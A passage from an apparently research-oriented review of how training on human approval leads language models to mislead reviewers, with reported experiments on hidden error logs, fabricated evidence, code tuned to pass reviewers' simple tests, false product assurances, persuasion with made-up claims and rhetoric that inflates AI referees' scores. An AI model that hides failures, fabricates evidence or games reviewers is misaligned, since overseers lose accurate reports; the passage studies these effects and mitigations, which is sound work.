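Training can reward misleading behaviour even if raters have no cognitive biases. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies raters who reason sensibly but see only part of what the model did. In its central example, an assistant installs software and can hide error messages from the log. The rater sees no errors and has to guess whether the assistant skipped the installation or tried it, failed and hid the failure. If the rater thinks hiding is unlikely, training teaches the assistant to hide errors.

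To state this exactly, let G be the true value of what happened and G_obs the value the rater expects after seeing the log. There are two ways for the rater to be wrong:

- The overestimation error is E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G).
- The underestimation error is E⁻ = max(0, G − G_obs).

It follows that G_obs − G = E⁺ − E⁻. Standard RLHF pushes the model towards the highest average G_obs, but the developer wants the highest average G. Suppose that no model has both. Then the model that looks best to the rater has a higher average G_obs and a lower average G than the truly best model, so its average E⁺ − E⁻ is also higher. The rater must therefore overestimate it more on average, underestimate it less, or both.

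Lang and colleagues call increased overestimation *deceptive inflation*, because the model looks better by making the rater believe something false. They call the other case *overjustification*, where the model sacrifices real performance to stop the rater from underrating it. Their example is an assistant that prints long, unwanted logs to prove that an installation succeeded. The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same log, that developers have unlimited comparisons and that training finds the optimum, so it describes what the reward favours rather than how strongly a real model will show either behaviour.

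The selective note in the billing example is deceptive inflation. Suppose a ready patch is worth 1 and an unready one is worth 0. A reviewer who reads the plain note knows the patch isn't ready and values it at 0. A reviewer who reads the selective note, which reports five passes, might think the patch has a 70% chance of being ready and value it at 0.7. Training would favour the selective note, though the patch is the same. A reviewer who assumed every unreported test had failed would remove this incentive, but might encourage the model to attach pages of test output to every patch.

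Developers could try to correct for what raters can't see. Lang and colleagues show in small simulations that a learning system can sometimes infer what the rater wants if it is given an exact description of what the rater believes on seeing each log. This led to the best behaviour in three of four cases where standard RLHF had failed, although they attribute one of these successes to luck. In the fourth, the assistant kept hiding errors because the rater's choices could not distinguish between outcomes that produced the same log. Nobody has such an exact description of a real rater's beliefs, but Lang and colleagues prove that small errors in it do limited damage when the rater's choices would otherwise be enough to determine what the rater wants.

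### An experiment with human reviewers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known test of these ideas on people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small models (about seven billion parameters) on two tasks and asked people to judge outputs from before and after training.

One task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The 35 reviewers were native English speakers hired online, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They had three minutes with the passage. The other task used APPS, a collection of programming problems with an average of 34 automated tests each. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to review each program and could run it on their own tests. The reviewers didn't know which model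 had produced an output, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

For the questions, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models. A task-specific one was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and a general one was trained on preferences from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare two models' answers. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. They had noticed that reviewers tended to write two or three simple tests, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the collection. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with reviewers' verdicts, nearly as high as the correlation of 0.63 between different reviewers' verdicts.

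Training made reviewers approve more outputs but barely increased the number that were correct. The changes that Wen and colleagues measured were as follows:

| Task and reward | Approval | Reviewers' error rate | Wrong approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
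| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column gives the share of incorrect outputs that reviewers accepted on problems the model got wrong both before and after training. The paper's summary gives the increases in this share as 24.1% for questions and 18.3% for programming, but these figures are percentage points. The relative increase was around 60% in both cases.

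Reviewers spent at least as much time checking the model's work after it was trained as before. They used the full three minutes on questions in both cases, and their time on programs rose slightly, from 540 to 558 seconds. Between 71% and 90% of reviewers, depending on the experiment, made more mistakes after the training, so the result did not come from a few gullible people.

Much of the change was in content, which a filter that neutralised tone would not remove. Both models invented evidence, but the untrained model's was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. The trained model invented more convincing evidence, such as statistics on the economic benefits of free academic journals, and picked quotations from the passage that seemed to support its answer. Its arguments also no longer contained contradictions.

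The trained model's programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so reviewers fell back on testing. But training had also made the programs good at passing the simple tests that reviewers write. One program passed every test its reviewer tried but only 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's program on the same problem. A rewriter might make such code easier to follow, which could help a reviewer find the mistake, but it wouldn't change the results of the reviewer's own tests.

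As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models with a reward for correct answers. The models answered correctly more often, and wrong approvals increased far less. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused most of the effect.

They also tried to detect misleading programs with a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. An earlier probe had caught a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to write flawed code when a trigger appeared, almost perfectly (99.3%, where 50% is chance). On the model trained for approval, even an improved version did little better than chance, so success on deliberately planted deception is weak evidence that a detector will work on deception that training produces unintentionally. The sleeper agent may have a distinct internal state for sabotage, which a model that has merely picked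 up a rewarded way of writing code lacks.

### Errors in the training setup

A year later, at the same conference, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll published *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, which argues that bugs may account for much of the result. They object to the claim that the experiment used a standard form of RLHF. They don't dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and they accept that this has happened in commercial products trained on users' reactions.

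The most serious problems are in the question-answering task. The code cut each passage to its first 482 tokens before giving it to the model. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check the shortened passages, and it rated them insufficient to settle the question in 88.6% of training examples. The reward models were not given the passage, so they could not check answers against it. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the trained model picked the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

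In the equation, these bugs shrink σq almost to zero. The model could hardly ever work out the right answer, and being right would not have earned it a higher reward, so persuasiveness was nearly all that training could improve.

Chandna and colleagues then corrected one of the three experiments, the one with questions and the general reward. They gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model, switched to Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and asked the model to reason before answering. Accuracy rose with the reward to about 70%, whereas in the original setup it had stayed near the 50% expected from guessing. When they used the new model and prompts with the original shortened passages, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The full passages explain most of the improvement in accuracy, while the new model or the new prompts were enough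 to stop the decline.

In a reply published with the critique, the original team say they made the reward models flawed on purpose, to imitate people who don't have time to check a long article. They say they neither told the model to deceive nor rewarded it for doing so, and that popular training software commonly cuts long texts. They still describe the deception as unintended, but accept that intention is a matter of degree. Chandna and colleagues point out that the paper mentions none of this, and that judges in the earlier studies it drew on had other help, such as a tool for verifying quotations.

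The reply is a reasonable defence of the reward models, because many real reviewers judge work without reading the sources. It is less convincing about the model itself, because a developer would not normally train a model to answer questions about a passage it hasn't seen, and would fix the problem after discovering it.

The programming result is more reliable. The experiment's code cut off the problem description in roughly a third of cases and limited programs to 384 tokens, which might have encouraged dense, unreadable code. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun this experiment, but they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the result. A greater reason for caution is that the model was rewarded for passing two easy tests, which is a crude measure. A developer with a full set of tests would use more of them.

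The critique also does not fully settle the human results, because Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the study with reviewers. Their corrected model gives fewer wrong answers, but nobody has measured whether people accept its remaining wrong answers more readily. The equation suggests they might, because training on approval raises persuasiveness even while it improves quality.

### Models that had the facts

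Other training studies avoid the problem of missing information. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) examined shopping assistants trained with RLHF to maximise customers' immediate satisfaction. The customer wanted a product with a certain feature but could see only the price. The researchers controlled whether the assistant's data showed that the cheapest product had the feature, showed that it didn't, or included no information about it. A second language model then classified what the assistant told the customer.

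When its data showed that the product lacked the feature, the assistant claimed that the product had it 11.8% of the time before training and 67.9% afterwards. Where the data didn't show either way, the rate of such claims rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. This made its claims much less useful. If half the products have the feature and the assistant's data always shows which, a customer told that a product has it would be correctly informed 88% of the time before training and only 59% afterwards. The assistant's answers to separate multiple-choice questions suggest that it still tracked the facts but no longer reported them reliably.

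This weakens the idea that models learn to mislead only when they lack the information to be right. However, the customers could not check any feature before judging, so good news earned more reward whether or not it was true. The study is good evidence about approval that people give before they can discover a mistake, but weaker evidence about reviewers who can run tests.

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, went further and rewarded persuasion alone. They used records of trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, from 1674 to 1913. One model played the prosecutor and another played a juror. The prosecutor had three turns to convince the juror, using a fixed list of evidence. The prosecutor's reward was the change in the juror's stated probability of conviction, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

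With a juror who began at 10%, a hundred training steps raised the average shift to 0.86 for both models, from 0.49 for the smaller and 0.37 for the larger. Fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six. The models also fabricated more when Wei and colleagues tested them on two tasks outside the training, selling houses and giving nutrition advice. They fabricated less with a less stubborn juror, who began at 50%.

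Honest methods could also earn a high reward. Wei and colleagues found that logical argument was associated with larger shifts in belief, as were fabrication, misrepresentation and pressure on the juror to change their mind. During training, the models got worse at recognising their own fabrications, especially when asked while still playing the prosecutor. So some of their false claims may have been mistakes rather than lies, unlike the shopping assistant's false assurances.

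This experiment tests an extreme case in which quality does not affect the reward. Ordinary RLHF does not reward persuasion so directly, and a model juror may be persuaded by things that would not persuade a person. The experiments by Wen and colleagues and by Liang and colleagues are closer to ordinary training, but in both, the reward was based on little information about the truth. Together with the corrected experiment, they suggest that how much a model learns to mislead depends heavily on how well the reward measures the quality of its output.

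### Penalising persuasion towards wrong answers

Telling a model which strategies are forbidden does not seem to be enough to stop it from using them. Wei and colleagues listed the forbidden strategies in the prompt and, in some versions, first trained the models on honest examples. Both measures reduced misconduct at first, but it returned as training for persuasion continued. Sometimes a model correctly identified a strategy as forbidden in its written reasoning, then used it in its argument anyway. Training the models to spot fabrications made them nearly perfect at this task but hardly changed how often they used forbidden strategies.

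Wei and colleagues got better results by subtracting 0.3 from the reward for each type of forbidden strategy that an auditing model found in a game. This cut the number of such strategies by more than half, and by up to 72% when the models had first learned from a stronger model's honest arguments. Without first learning from those arguments, the shift in the juror's belief grew by only about a quarter during training, compared with at least three quarters in the runs without a penalty. Pressure on the juror fell more than distortion of the facts. The same auditor supplied the penalties and measured the results, so part of the improvement may come from models learning to use strategies the auditor misses.

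Shapira and colleagues propose a narrower penalty for sycophancy. It lowers the reward for agreeing with the user just enough to stop training from making the model more sycophantic, and otherwise changes the trained model as little as possible. Any sycophancy the model already had remains.

Both penalties target particular behaviours, so a new way of misleading people might escape them. An alternative is to penalise the result, by punishing the model whenever it convinces people of a wrong answer. Let v, between 0 and 1, be how convinced the reviewer is. The model earns v if its answer is right and loses λv if it is wrong, where λ sets the severity of the penalty. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is:

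v · [p − λ(1 − p)]

The model gains from persuading the reviewer only when p, its probability of being right, is greater than λ/(1 + λ). With λ = 4, that threshold is 80%, and otherwise the model does best to leave the reviewer unconvinced. This would also discourage selective omission. The selective note in the billing example contains no false sentence for an auditor to find, but it would still lower the model's reward if the reviewer approved the patch.

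The penalty requires someone to know the right answer. For the billing patch, the developer could run all 20 tests and keep the results from the reviewer. For QuALITY, three to five people read each passage without a time limit and together settled the answer. One reason for a developer with an answer key to still reward approval is that it encourages the model to explain right answers well. Wen and colleagues trained a model purely on correct answers, and its explanations left reviewers unsure.

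Ideally, a model trained this way would also be honest on questions without an answer key, but it could learn to be careful only with anything that resembles a test question and persuasive elsewhere. The fuzzy tasks in alignment research that worry Bowkis and colleagues are especially difficult, because even experts given more time might share the same mistake. Their answer key would then contain the mistake, and training would penalize a model for persuading people of the truth.

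## Experiments on what persuades human readers: wording or information?

Rewriting model text in neutral wording could prevent many wrong approvals if compliments, confident phrases and vivid stories are what mainly persuade readers, but it would change little if readers are persuaded mainly by facts and arguments. The largest experiments on which of these persuades readers more concern political opinions, and only a few smaller ones use tasks that resemble review.

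### Eight ways to argue about politics

In 2025, researchers from AISI, the University of Oxford and other institutions published a study of nearly 77,000 UK adults (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*). Participants each had a text conversation with one of 19 language models, which argued for a set position on one of 707 political issues, and then rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in average agreement between these participants and a control group who had no such conversation.

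The researchers randomly gave the model one of eight instructions. The basic instruction was to be as persuasive as possible. Others named a strategy, such as telling stories, appealing to the participant's moral values, or deep canvassing, a campaigning technique that relies on listening and sharing personal experiences. The instruction to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving agreement by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction. The next best strategy beat the basic instruction by 1.4 points, while moral appeals and deep canvassing did worse than it.

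The researchers then counted the checkable claims in each conversation, a measure they call *information density*. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Differences in density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion across all conditions, and for 75% among models that had been through a developer's own training. Tailoring the argument to the individual mattered much less. Models that were given a participant's initial opinion and reasons, or were trained on such details along with people's age, politics and other characteristics, were only 0.4 points more persuasive on average.

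The study did not test whether wording matters on its own. A model that tells a story instead of citing evidence changes its content as well as its framing. All eight instructions also produced the fluent prose typical of language models, so comparing them could not reveal an effect of fluency. The researchers randomized the instructions but not the number of claims, so the link between claims and persuasion could partly reflect other differences between the conversations. The study does show that asking a model for evidence works better than asking it for several well-known psychological techniques, but not how much of the effect would remain if the same evidence came in flat prose.

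Most reviewers also read a finished text and don't debate with its author. Some participants in the study only read a 200-word persuasive message, which moved agreement by 6.1 points when GPT-4o wrote it and 6.9 points when GPT-4.5 did. Conversations with the same models were 41% and 52% more persuasive, so the main results probably overstate how much a written report would persuade its readers.

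### AI against expert persuaders

The same group then compared AI with skilled human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. The AI persuaders were models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. In the three experiments on political attitudes, all the models were told to supply information, the instruction that had worked best in 2025. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. They rated their agreement with one of ten UK policy positions before and after the conversation, and the control group discussed a neutral topic with an AI.

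The human persuaders had strong incentives. The debaters, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, chose the ten positions themselves, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI still beat every group:

| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved agreement | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
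| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity Save the Children. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by about 7p and the AI raised it by about 21p. The AI was instructed to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. The result makes it harder to argue that participants merely moved a slider to please the researchers, although they could give up at most £1.

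When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. This fading matters a lot for elections but less for review, because a reviewer usually approves or rejects a text soon after reading it.

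The AI's replies had averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. To find out why the AI won, the researchers ran a second experiment in which a restricted version of it had to keep its replies to about 54 words and wait about 95 seconds before sending them. Meanwhile, 43 of the debaters came back for eight hours of coaching. A practice tool showed them how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and what the AI would have said at any point.

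The coaching raised the debaters' persuasiveness by 1.0 point, which was not statistically significant. The unrestricted AI beat the coached debaters by 4.1 points. The restricted AI tied with them (difference of 0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

The restriction cut the AI's checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. It also lowered participants' ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned, each by about 12 points out of 100. Their ratings of how much they enjoyed the conversation and how well their partner understood them fell by about half as much. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasion. Human persuaders who said they relied on stories, values or open questions were no more persuasive than those who relied on facts.

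Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the AI's advantage comes from delivering more information. The evidence for this is good, but the restriction gave participants both less information and more time to think about it. The researchers suggest that long, rapid messages may leave people less chance to think of counterarguments.

The number of claims also can't be the whole explanation. Coaching increased the debaters' claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies a total of between four and five. The restricted AI made about 12 and was no more persuasive. The debaters may have picked better claims or had some other advantage.

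### Good evidence or claims that nobody can check

If text persuades readers mostly through the information it contains, they may be right to be persuaded, since more claims can mean more evidence. But readers who can't check the claims may be just as impressed by a long list of false or carefully selected ones.

The billing patch shows how close these two cases can be. Suppose the reviewer thinks it equally likely that the patch passes all 20 tests and that it fails exactly two. The cover note reports that n tests passed. If someone had picked those tests at random, the chance of missing both failures in a faulty patch would be:

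(20 − n)(19 − n) / (20 × 19)

If the model picked five tests before seeing the results, a faulty patch would have a 55% chance of passing them all, so a note reporting five passes should raise the reviewer's confidence in the patch from 50% to 64%. Ten passes should raise it to 81%, and 15 to 95%, so in this case a reviewer is right to find longer lists more convincing. But if the model picked the tests after seeing the results, it could list 15 passes for a sound patch or a faulty one, and the reviewer's confidence should stay at 50%. The reviewer often can't see how the model chose the tests.

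In the political experiments, more persuasive conversations tended to be less accurate. In the 2025 study, a language model with web search rated 81% of the claims as accurate, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. But when GPT-4o (the March 2025 version) was told to supply facts and evidence, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that an AI combining the most persuasive model, instruction and training would make 22.5 claims per conversation, of which 30% (nearly seven) would be inaccurate. The average AI in the study made 5.6 claims per conversation, of which 16% (about one) were inaccurate.

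The false claims may be a by-product of making more claims, rather than what persuades people. In one part of the 2025 study, telling a model to use fabricated information did not make it more persuasive. This is a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Conversations with more inaccurate claims were also no more persuasive once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims, which is stronger evidence.

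False claims may not make a conversation more persuasive, but they don't seem to make it less persuasive either. In the 2026 experiments, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Participants also rated whether their partner had "lied or made things up", and these ratings had almost no correlation (r = 0.05) with the share of claims that were inaccurate. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated with feeling that one had learned a lot as accurate claims were. This is not very surprising, because participants had less than half a minute for each claim, with 37 claims in roughly a quarter of an hour.

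None of this gives a rate of wrong approvals, because a political position has no correct answer to check against. Someone who changes their mind about housing policy after hearing 30 mostly accurate claims may now hold a better opinion. A code reviewer's verdict, by contrast, can be wrong, and the reviewer may have tools to check it. Expertise probably helps too. In the 2026 experiments, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among participants who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more. But the participants were members of the public, so this difference may be a poor guide to how specialists respond to reports in their own field.

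### Explanations for answers and predictions

An early experiment on explanations was closer to what reviewers do. Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, asked models to argue for wrong answers to 500 multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. Online workers rated how convincing each wrong answer was, from 1 to 5, before and after reading the explanation. The average rating rose from 2.96 to 3.53 with GPT-4's explanations, from 3.66 to 3.72 with Claude's, and from 3.74 to 3.84 with GPT-3.5's.

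All three increases were statistically significant, but they are hard to interpret. Workers' ratings before they read any explanation ranged from 2.96 to 3.74 across the three groups, a larger difference than any of the increases, although the questions seem to have been the same for all three models. GPT-4's explanations had the largest effect partly because its group started so low, and even after reading them, that group found the wrong answers less convincing than the other two groups did.

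The wrong answers were also nearly right, because the researchers deliberately chose the second-best option for each question. One question was what the government sometimes has too much of, and GPT-3.5 generated an explanation supporting "trouble", which counted as wrong. A worker who found that answer more plausible after reading the explanation was not obviously mistaken. Workers also didn't have to choose an answer, so the experiment did not measure accuracy.

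It is more useful as a record of how models defend a wrong answer. A second model, GPT-4 Turbo, checked the explanations for ten persuasive strategies. It found selective evidence in 79% of GPT-4's explanations for these questions, inflated confidence in 38%, and appeals to authority in 5%. However, GPT-4 had been prompted to argue strongly and not admit that any other option was possible, so these figures don't show how often models use these strategies when someone asks for an ordinary explanation.

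A more recent experiment, *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), did measure accuracy. It had 320 people make 20 decisions each. Half of them judged whether a student would pass a class, and the other half judged whether a person earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a table of facts about the individual and a prediction by GPT-4o, which was right about 70% of the time. Some participants got no explanation of the prediction, while others got one that was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive. After each decision, participants learned whether they had been right.

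The explanations made no significant difference to accuracy, but they did affect how often people followed the AI. People who saw a neutral explanation did so significantly more often than people who saw only the prediction, although the effect was small. The somewhat persuasive explanations had a similar effect that fell just short of significance. The extremely persuasive ones seemed to work less well, perhaps because readers found them overdone.

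In an exploratory analysis, much of the increase in following the AI came from cases where the AI was wrong, which may explain why people did not become more accurate. People who saw only the prediction were fairly good at telling when to ignore it, but those who saw an explanation were worse at this. The explanations contained little new evidence, since GPT-4o had made its predictions from the same facts that participants could see in the table, so the extra trust probably came from having an argument to read.

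This result counts against filtering wording. Rewriting the extremely persuasive explanations in neutral language would have made them similar to the neutral ones, which people followed at least as often. If overdone language makes readers suspicious, removing it could make a wrong prediction more convincing. The experiment did not test this directly, and the pattern might differ for reviewers who don't find out after each decision whether they were right.

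### Evidence that readers are hard to fool

Tom Stafford, a psychologist at the University of Sheffield, sees the political experiments as good news. In a December 2025 newsletter (Stafford, *Language models are persuasive*), he argues that models change people's minds the way other people do, by citing evidence and making arguments. If relevant facts work better than psychological tricks, then people are more reasonable than many fear. He expects false claims to be a limited problem in the long run, because people will stop trusting models that prove unreliable. He compares models to books, which have been able to contain lies for thousands of years without making it possible to convince people of just any claim.

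The best evidence for this view comes from a quiz experiment by Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. Participants earned money for correctly answering ten questions, each with two options. Some worked alone, while others chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or with a human who earned money for persuading them. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Participants knew that their partner might be an AI and might not be helpful.

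People who worked alone got 70.2% of answers right. This rose to 82.4% when Claude argued for the right answer and fell to 55.1% when it argued for the wrong one. Readers gave more weight to good arguments than to bad ones. Claude's honest arguments corrected about two fifths of the answers that people would otherwise have got wrong, while its misleading arguments led them to get wrong about a fifth of those they would otherwise have got right. A second experiment with DeepSeek v3 gave similar proportions, about a third and a quarter.

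Some of this difference may come from knowledge rather than vigilance, since a person who knows the answer to a trivia question is harder to mislead than one who is guessing. But participants also seemed to learn during the quiz. They followed Claude's misleading arguments less often as the quiz went on, by about 1.6 percentage points per question, while their willingness to follow its honest arguments did not fall significantly.

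Liu and colleagues also compared how often participants followed Claude before and after they had clearly seen through one of its arguments, meaning that they stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one. Participants followed Claude 72.6% of the time before this happened and 60.5% of the time afterward. The same drop did not appear with human persuaders, though it should have if these participants were simply knowledgeable people who were harder to persuade throughout.

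Vigilance was easier in the quiz than in most review work, because the instructions warned participants that their partner might be unhelpful, and the partner argued for the wrong answer half the time. A reviewer whose coding assistant is usually right has less reason to be suspicious and fewer chances to catch its mistakes. Learning also depends on noticing mistakes, which is why feedback mattered so much in the experiment by Jones and colleagues. Stafford's argument has the same weakness, since people can lose trust in an unreliable model only if they discover that it is unreliable.

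Even in these favourable conditions, participants chose the wrong answer 45.7% of the time when Claude argued for it, compared with 35.4% when a paid human persuader did. They resisted most attempts, but a company that relied on such reviewers would still approve a lot of bad work.

### Words of conviction

The quiz also provides some evidence that wording matters. Liu and colleagues counted words that express an extreme degree, such as "completely" and "totally". Claude used them more often than the human persuaders did, and participants were more likely to follow persuaders who used them. In a statistical model, these words accounted for about 1.5 points of Claude's roughly 8-point overall lead. Hedges such as "maybe" and "probably" had no clear effect. Length also had no clear effect once the model included the other features, although Claude wrote about five times as many words per question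 as the human persuaders.

In the 2026 experiments with expert persuaders, however, the AI used fewer words of this kind and fewer hedges than its human opponents, and adjusting for these differences did not reduce its lead. DeepSeek also fits the quiz result poorly, because it used extreme words more often than Claude but was less persuasive overall. Confident vocabulary may help a little in a short argument about a trivia question, where there is little evidence to offer, and matter less in a long conversation full of facts.

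These analyses compare texts that differ in many ways besides the words the researchers counted. A persuader who writes "completely" may also have a better argument, and a text can sound certain without any of those words, for example by leaving out every qualification. To separate the effects of wording and content, an experiment has to change one while holding the other fixed.

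## Experiments that change the wording and keep the content

The plain and flattering cover notes for the billing patch report the same test results. If researchers gave each note to a few hundred randomly chosen reviewers, and more of them approved the patch after reading the flattering one, the difference would have to come from the wording. This counterfactual design keeps the claims fixed and varies the presentation, so that researchers can attribute any change in the verdict to the presentation. The selective note wouldn't work in this experiment because its content is different.

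For a text with content S and style T, and a judge who gives it the score J(S, T), the effect of changing the style to T′ is:

Δ = J(S, T′) − J(S, T)

The subtraction isolates style only if S is the same in both versions, which is hard to guarantee when someone rewrites a long text. Rewriting can also change a score for reasons unrelated to the style under study, such as fixing a clumsy sentence. Researchers can allow for this by comparing the rewritten text with a neutral paraphrase, or with a version whose style was changed in the opposite direction.

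Two studies published in August 2026 applied this design to thousands of texts. Both used AI models as judges, so their results may not hold for people.

### Papers rewritten for AI referees

In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) started with 120 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. They chose 20 from each of six bands of average human rating, from weak papers to very strong ones, and removed the authors' names and other identifying details.

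Two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, then rewrote every paper in full. Each model varied six dimensions of rhetoric, one at a time and in two opposite directions, producing 12 versions of each paper. The two models produced 2,880 versions in all. Further rewrites that combined the changes brought the collection to 4,200 papers, including the originals. Five AI referees rated the papers without being told which version they had. The main outcome was the overall rating, on a scale up to 10 where 6 means acceptable.

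To hold the content constant, Li and colleagues instructed the rewriters to preserve each paper's methods, settings, reported values, comparisons and findings. A program then compared the citations, cross-references, links, image files, code, bibliography and most of the mathematics with the original. It sent any version with a forbidden change back to the rewriter to fix, and the researchers discarded versions that the rewriter couldn't fix. But the rewriters could revise prose, captions and tables, and the program did not check whether the claims in them had stayed the same, so a version that dropped a "probably" from its discussion section would have passed.

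The table shows how much each kind of rewriting changed the overall rating relative to the original, averaged over rewriters, referees and instructions. The gap is the difference between the two directions.

| Dimension | Positive version | Negative version | Positive | Negative | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence framing | Stresses the reported comparisons | Plays down comparative advantages | +0.29 | −0.30 | 0.59 |
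| Novelty stance | States claims and novelty assertively | States them cautiously | +0.19 | −0.35 | 0.54 |
| Scope framing | As broad as the evidence supports | Tied to the settings tested | +0.14 | −0.29 | 0.43 |
| Contribution salience | Signposts the contributions | Works them into the narrative | +0.19 | +0.05 | 0.14 |
| Technical register | More formal | Plainer | +0.14 | +0.03 | 0.11 |
| Linguistic complexity | Sophisticated vocabulary and syntax | Simple vocabulary and syntax | +0.02 | +0.01 | 0.01 |

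A difference of half a rating point can decide whether a paper is accepted. The positive evidence versions received ratings of 6 or more 13 percentage points more often than the negative ones. The difference was 12 percentage points for novelty and 9 for scope. Some combinations of rewriter, referee and instructions showed larger effects than the average, and stressing the evidence raised the rating by as much as 0.93.

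Elaborate vocabulary made almost no difference to the AI referees' marks. The referees responded to how firmly a paper stated its claims and how prominently it displayed its evidence. These are again matters of hedging and emphasis, which a filter can't easily separate from content. For claims about novelty and scope, cautious wording lowered a paper's marks more than bold wording raised them, and Li and colleagues warn that AI referees may be penalising authors who are appropriately careful. How a paper framed its novelty and evidence affected its marks for soundness and contribution more than its marks for presentation, so the referees seem to have taken the wording as information about the science.

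The result for evidence framing may not be purely about wording, because emphasis also affects which facts a reader notices. For example, a rewriter can leave a number in a table but delete the sentence that drew attention to it. The paper still contains the number, but a referee is less likely to take it into account.

Scores also changed in a way that had little to do with rhetoric. Under the standard instructions, versions that stressed the evidence gained 1.05 points on average if the referee had given the original 3 or less, and lost 0.19 if it had given the original 8 or more. Much of this could be regression to the mean. AI referees do not always give the same text the same score, so a paper that scored low by chance will tend to score higher the next time, even if the text is the same. A paper already near the top of the scale also has little room to rise. Comparing the positive and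 negative versions avoids the problem, because the original's score cancels out. The gaps for evidence, novelty and scope were in the expected direction in more than 100 of the 120 papers, and papers that human referees had rated highly were no more resistant to the changes in wording than the rest.

Li and colleagues gave the AI referees strict instructions to require concrete evidence for high ratings and not to reward presentation unless it changed the scientific assessment. The average rating of the rewritten papers fell from 6.3 to 4.9, but the referees became no less sensitive to wording. The gap in ratings between positive and negative versions grew from 0.46 to 0.72 for evidence framing and from 0.47 to 0.61 for novelty, and hardly changed for scope. The researchers found no consistent change across the five referees, so these results don't show that strict instructions increase sensitivity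 to wording.

The choice of rewriter also mattered. Li and colleagues gave Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 the same instructions to make all six positive changes at once. Opus 4.8's versions gained 0.38 points on average, and GPT-5.5's gained only 0.03. A second round of rewriting raised the scores of Opus 4.8's versions a little more, and a third added almost nothing. Showing the rewriter an AI referee's comments worked no better than asking it to rewrite the paper again.

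### Research ideas in fifteen versions

The peer-review study didn't vary the quality of the science, so it can't show whether its referees were more sensitive to wording than to substance. In *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) vary both in *SciStyleBench*, a test they designed for AI judges of research ideas. They took 600 ideas from papers at two machine learning conferences and had the model DeepSeek-V3 produce 15 versions of each. Some versions change only the style, for example by making the idea sound visionary or overconfident. Others change the substance, by removing the support for the idea, adding a logical flaw or adding useful information. A few change both, for example by presenting a hollow idea in grand language.

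Their Style Bias Index measures how much a judge's score depends on style when the substance is the same. It uses a plain version of each idea as a reference and a neutral paraphrase as a control for rewording:

SBI = average of |(J(styled) − J(plain)) − (J(paraphrase) − J(plain))|

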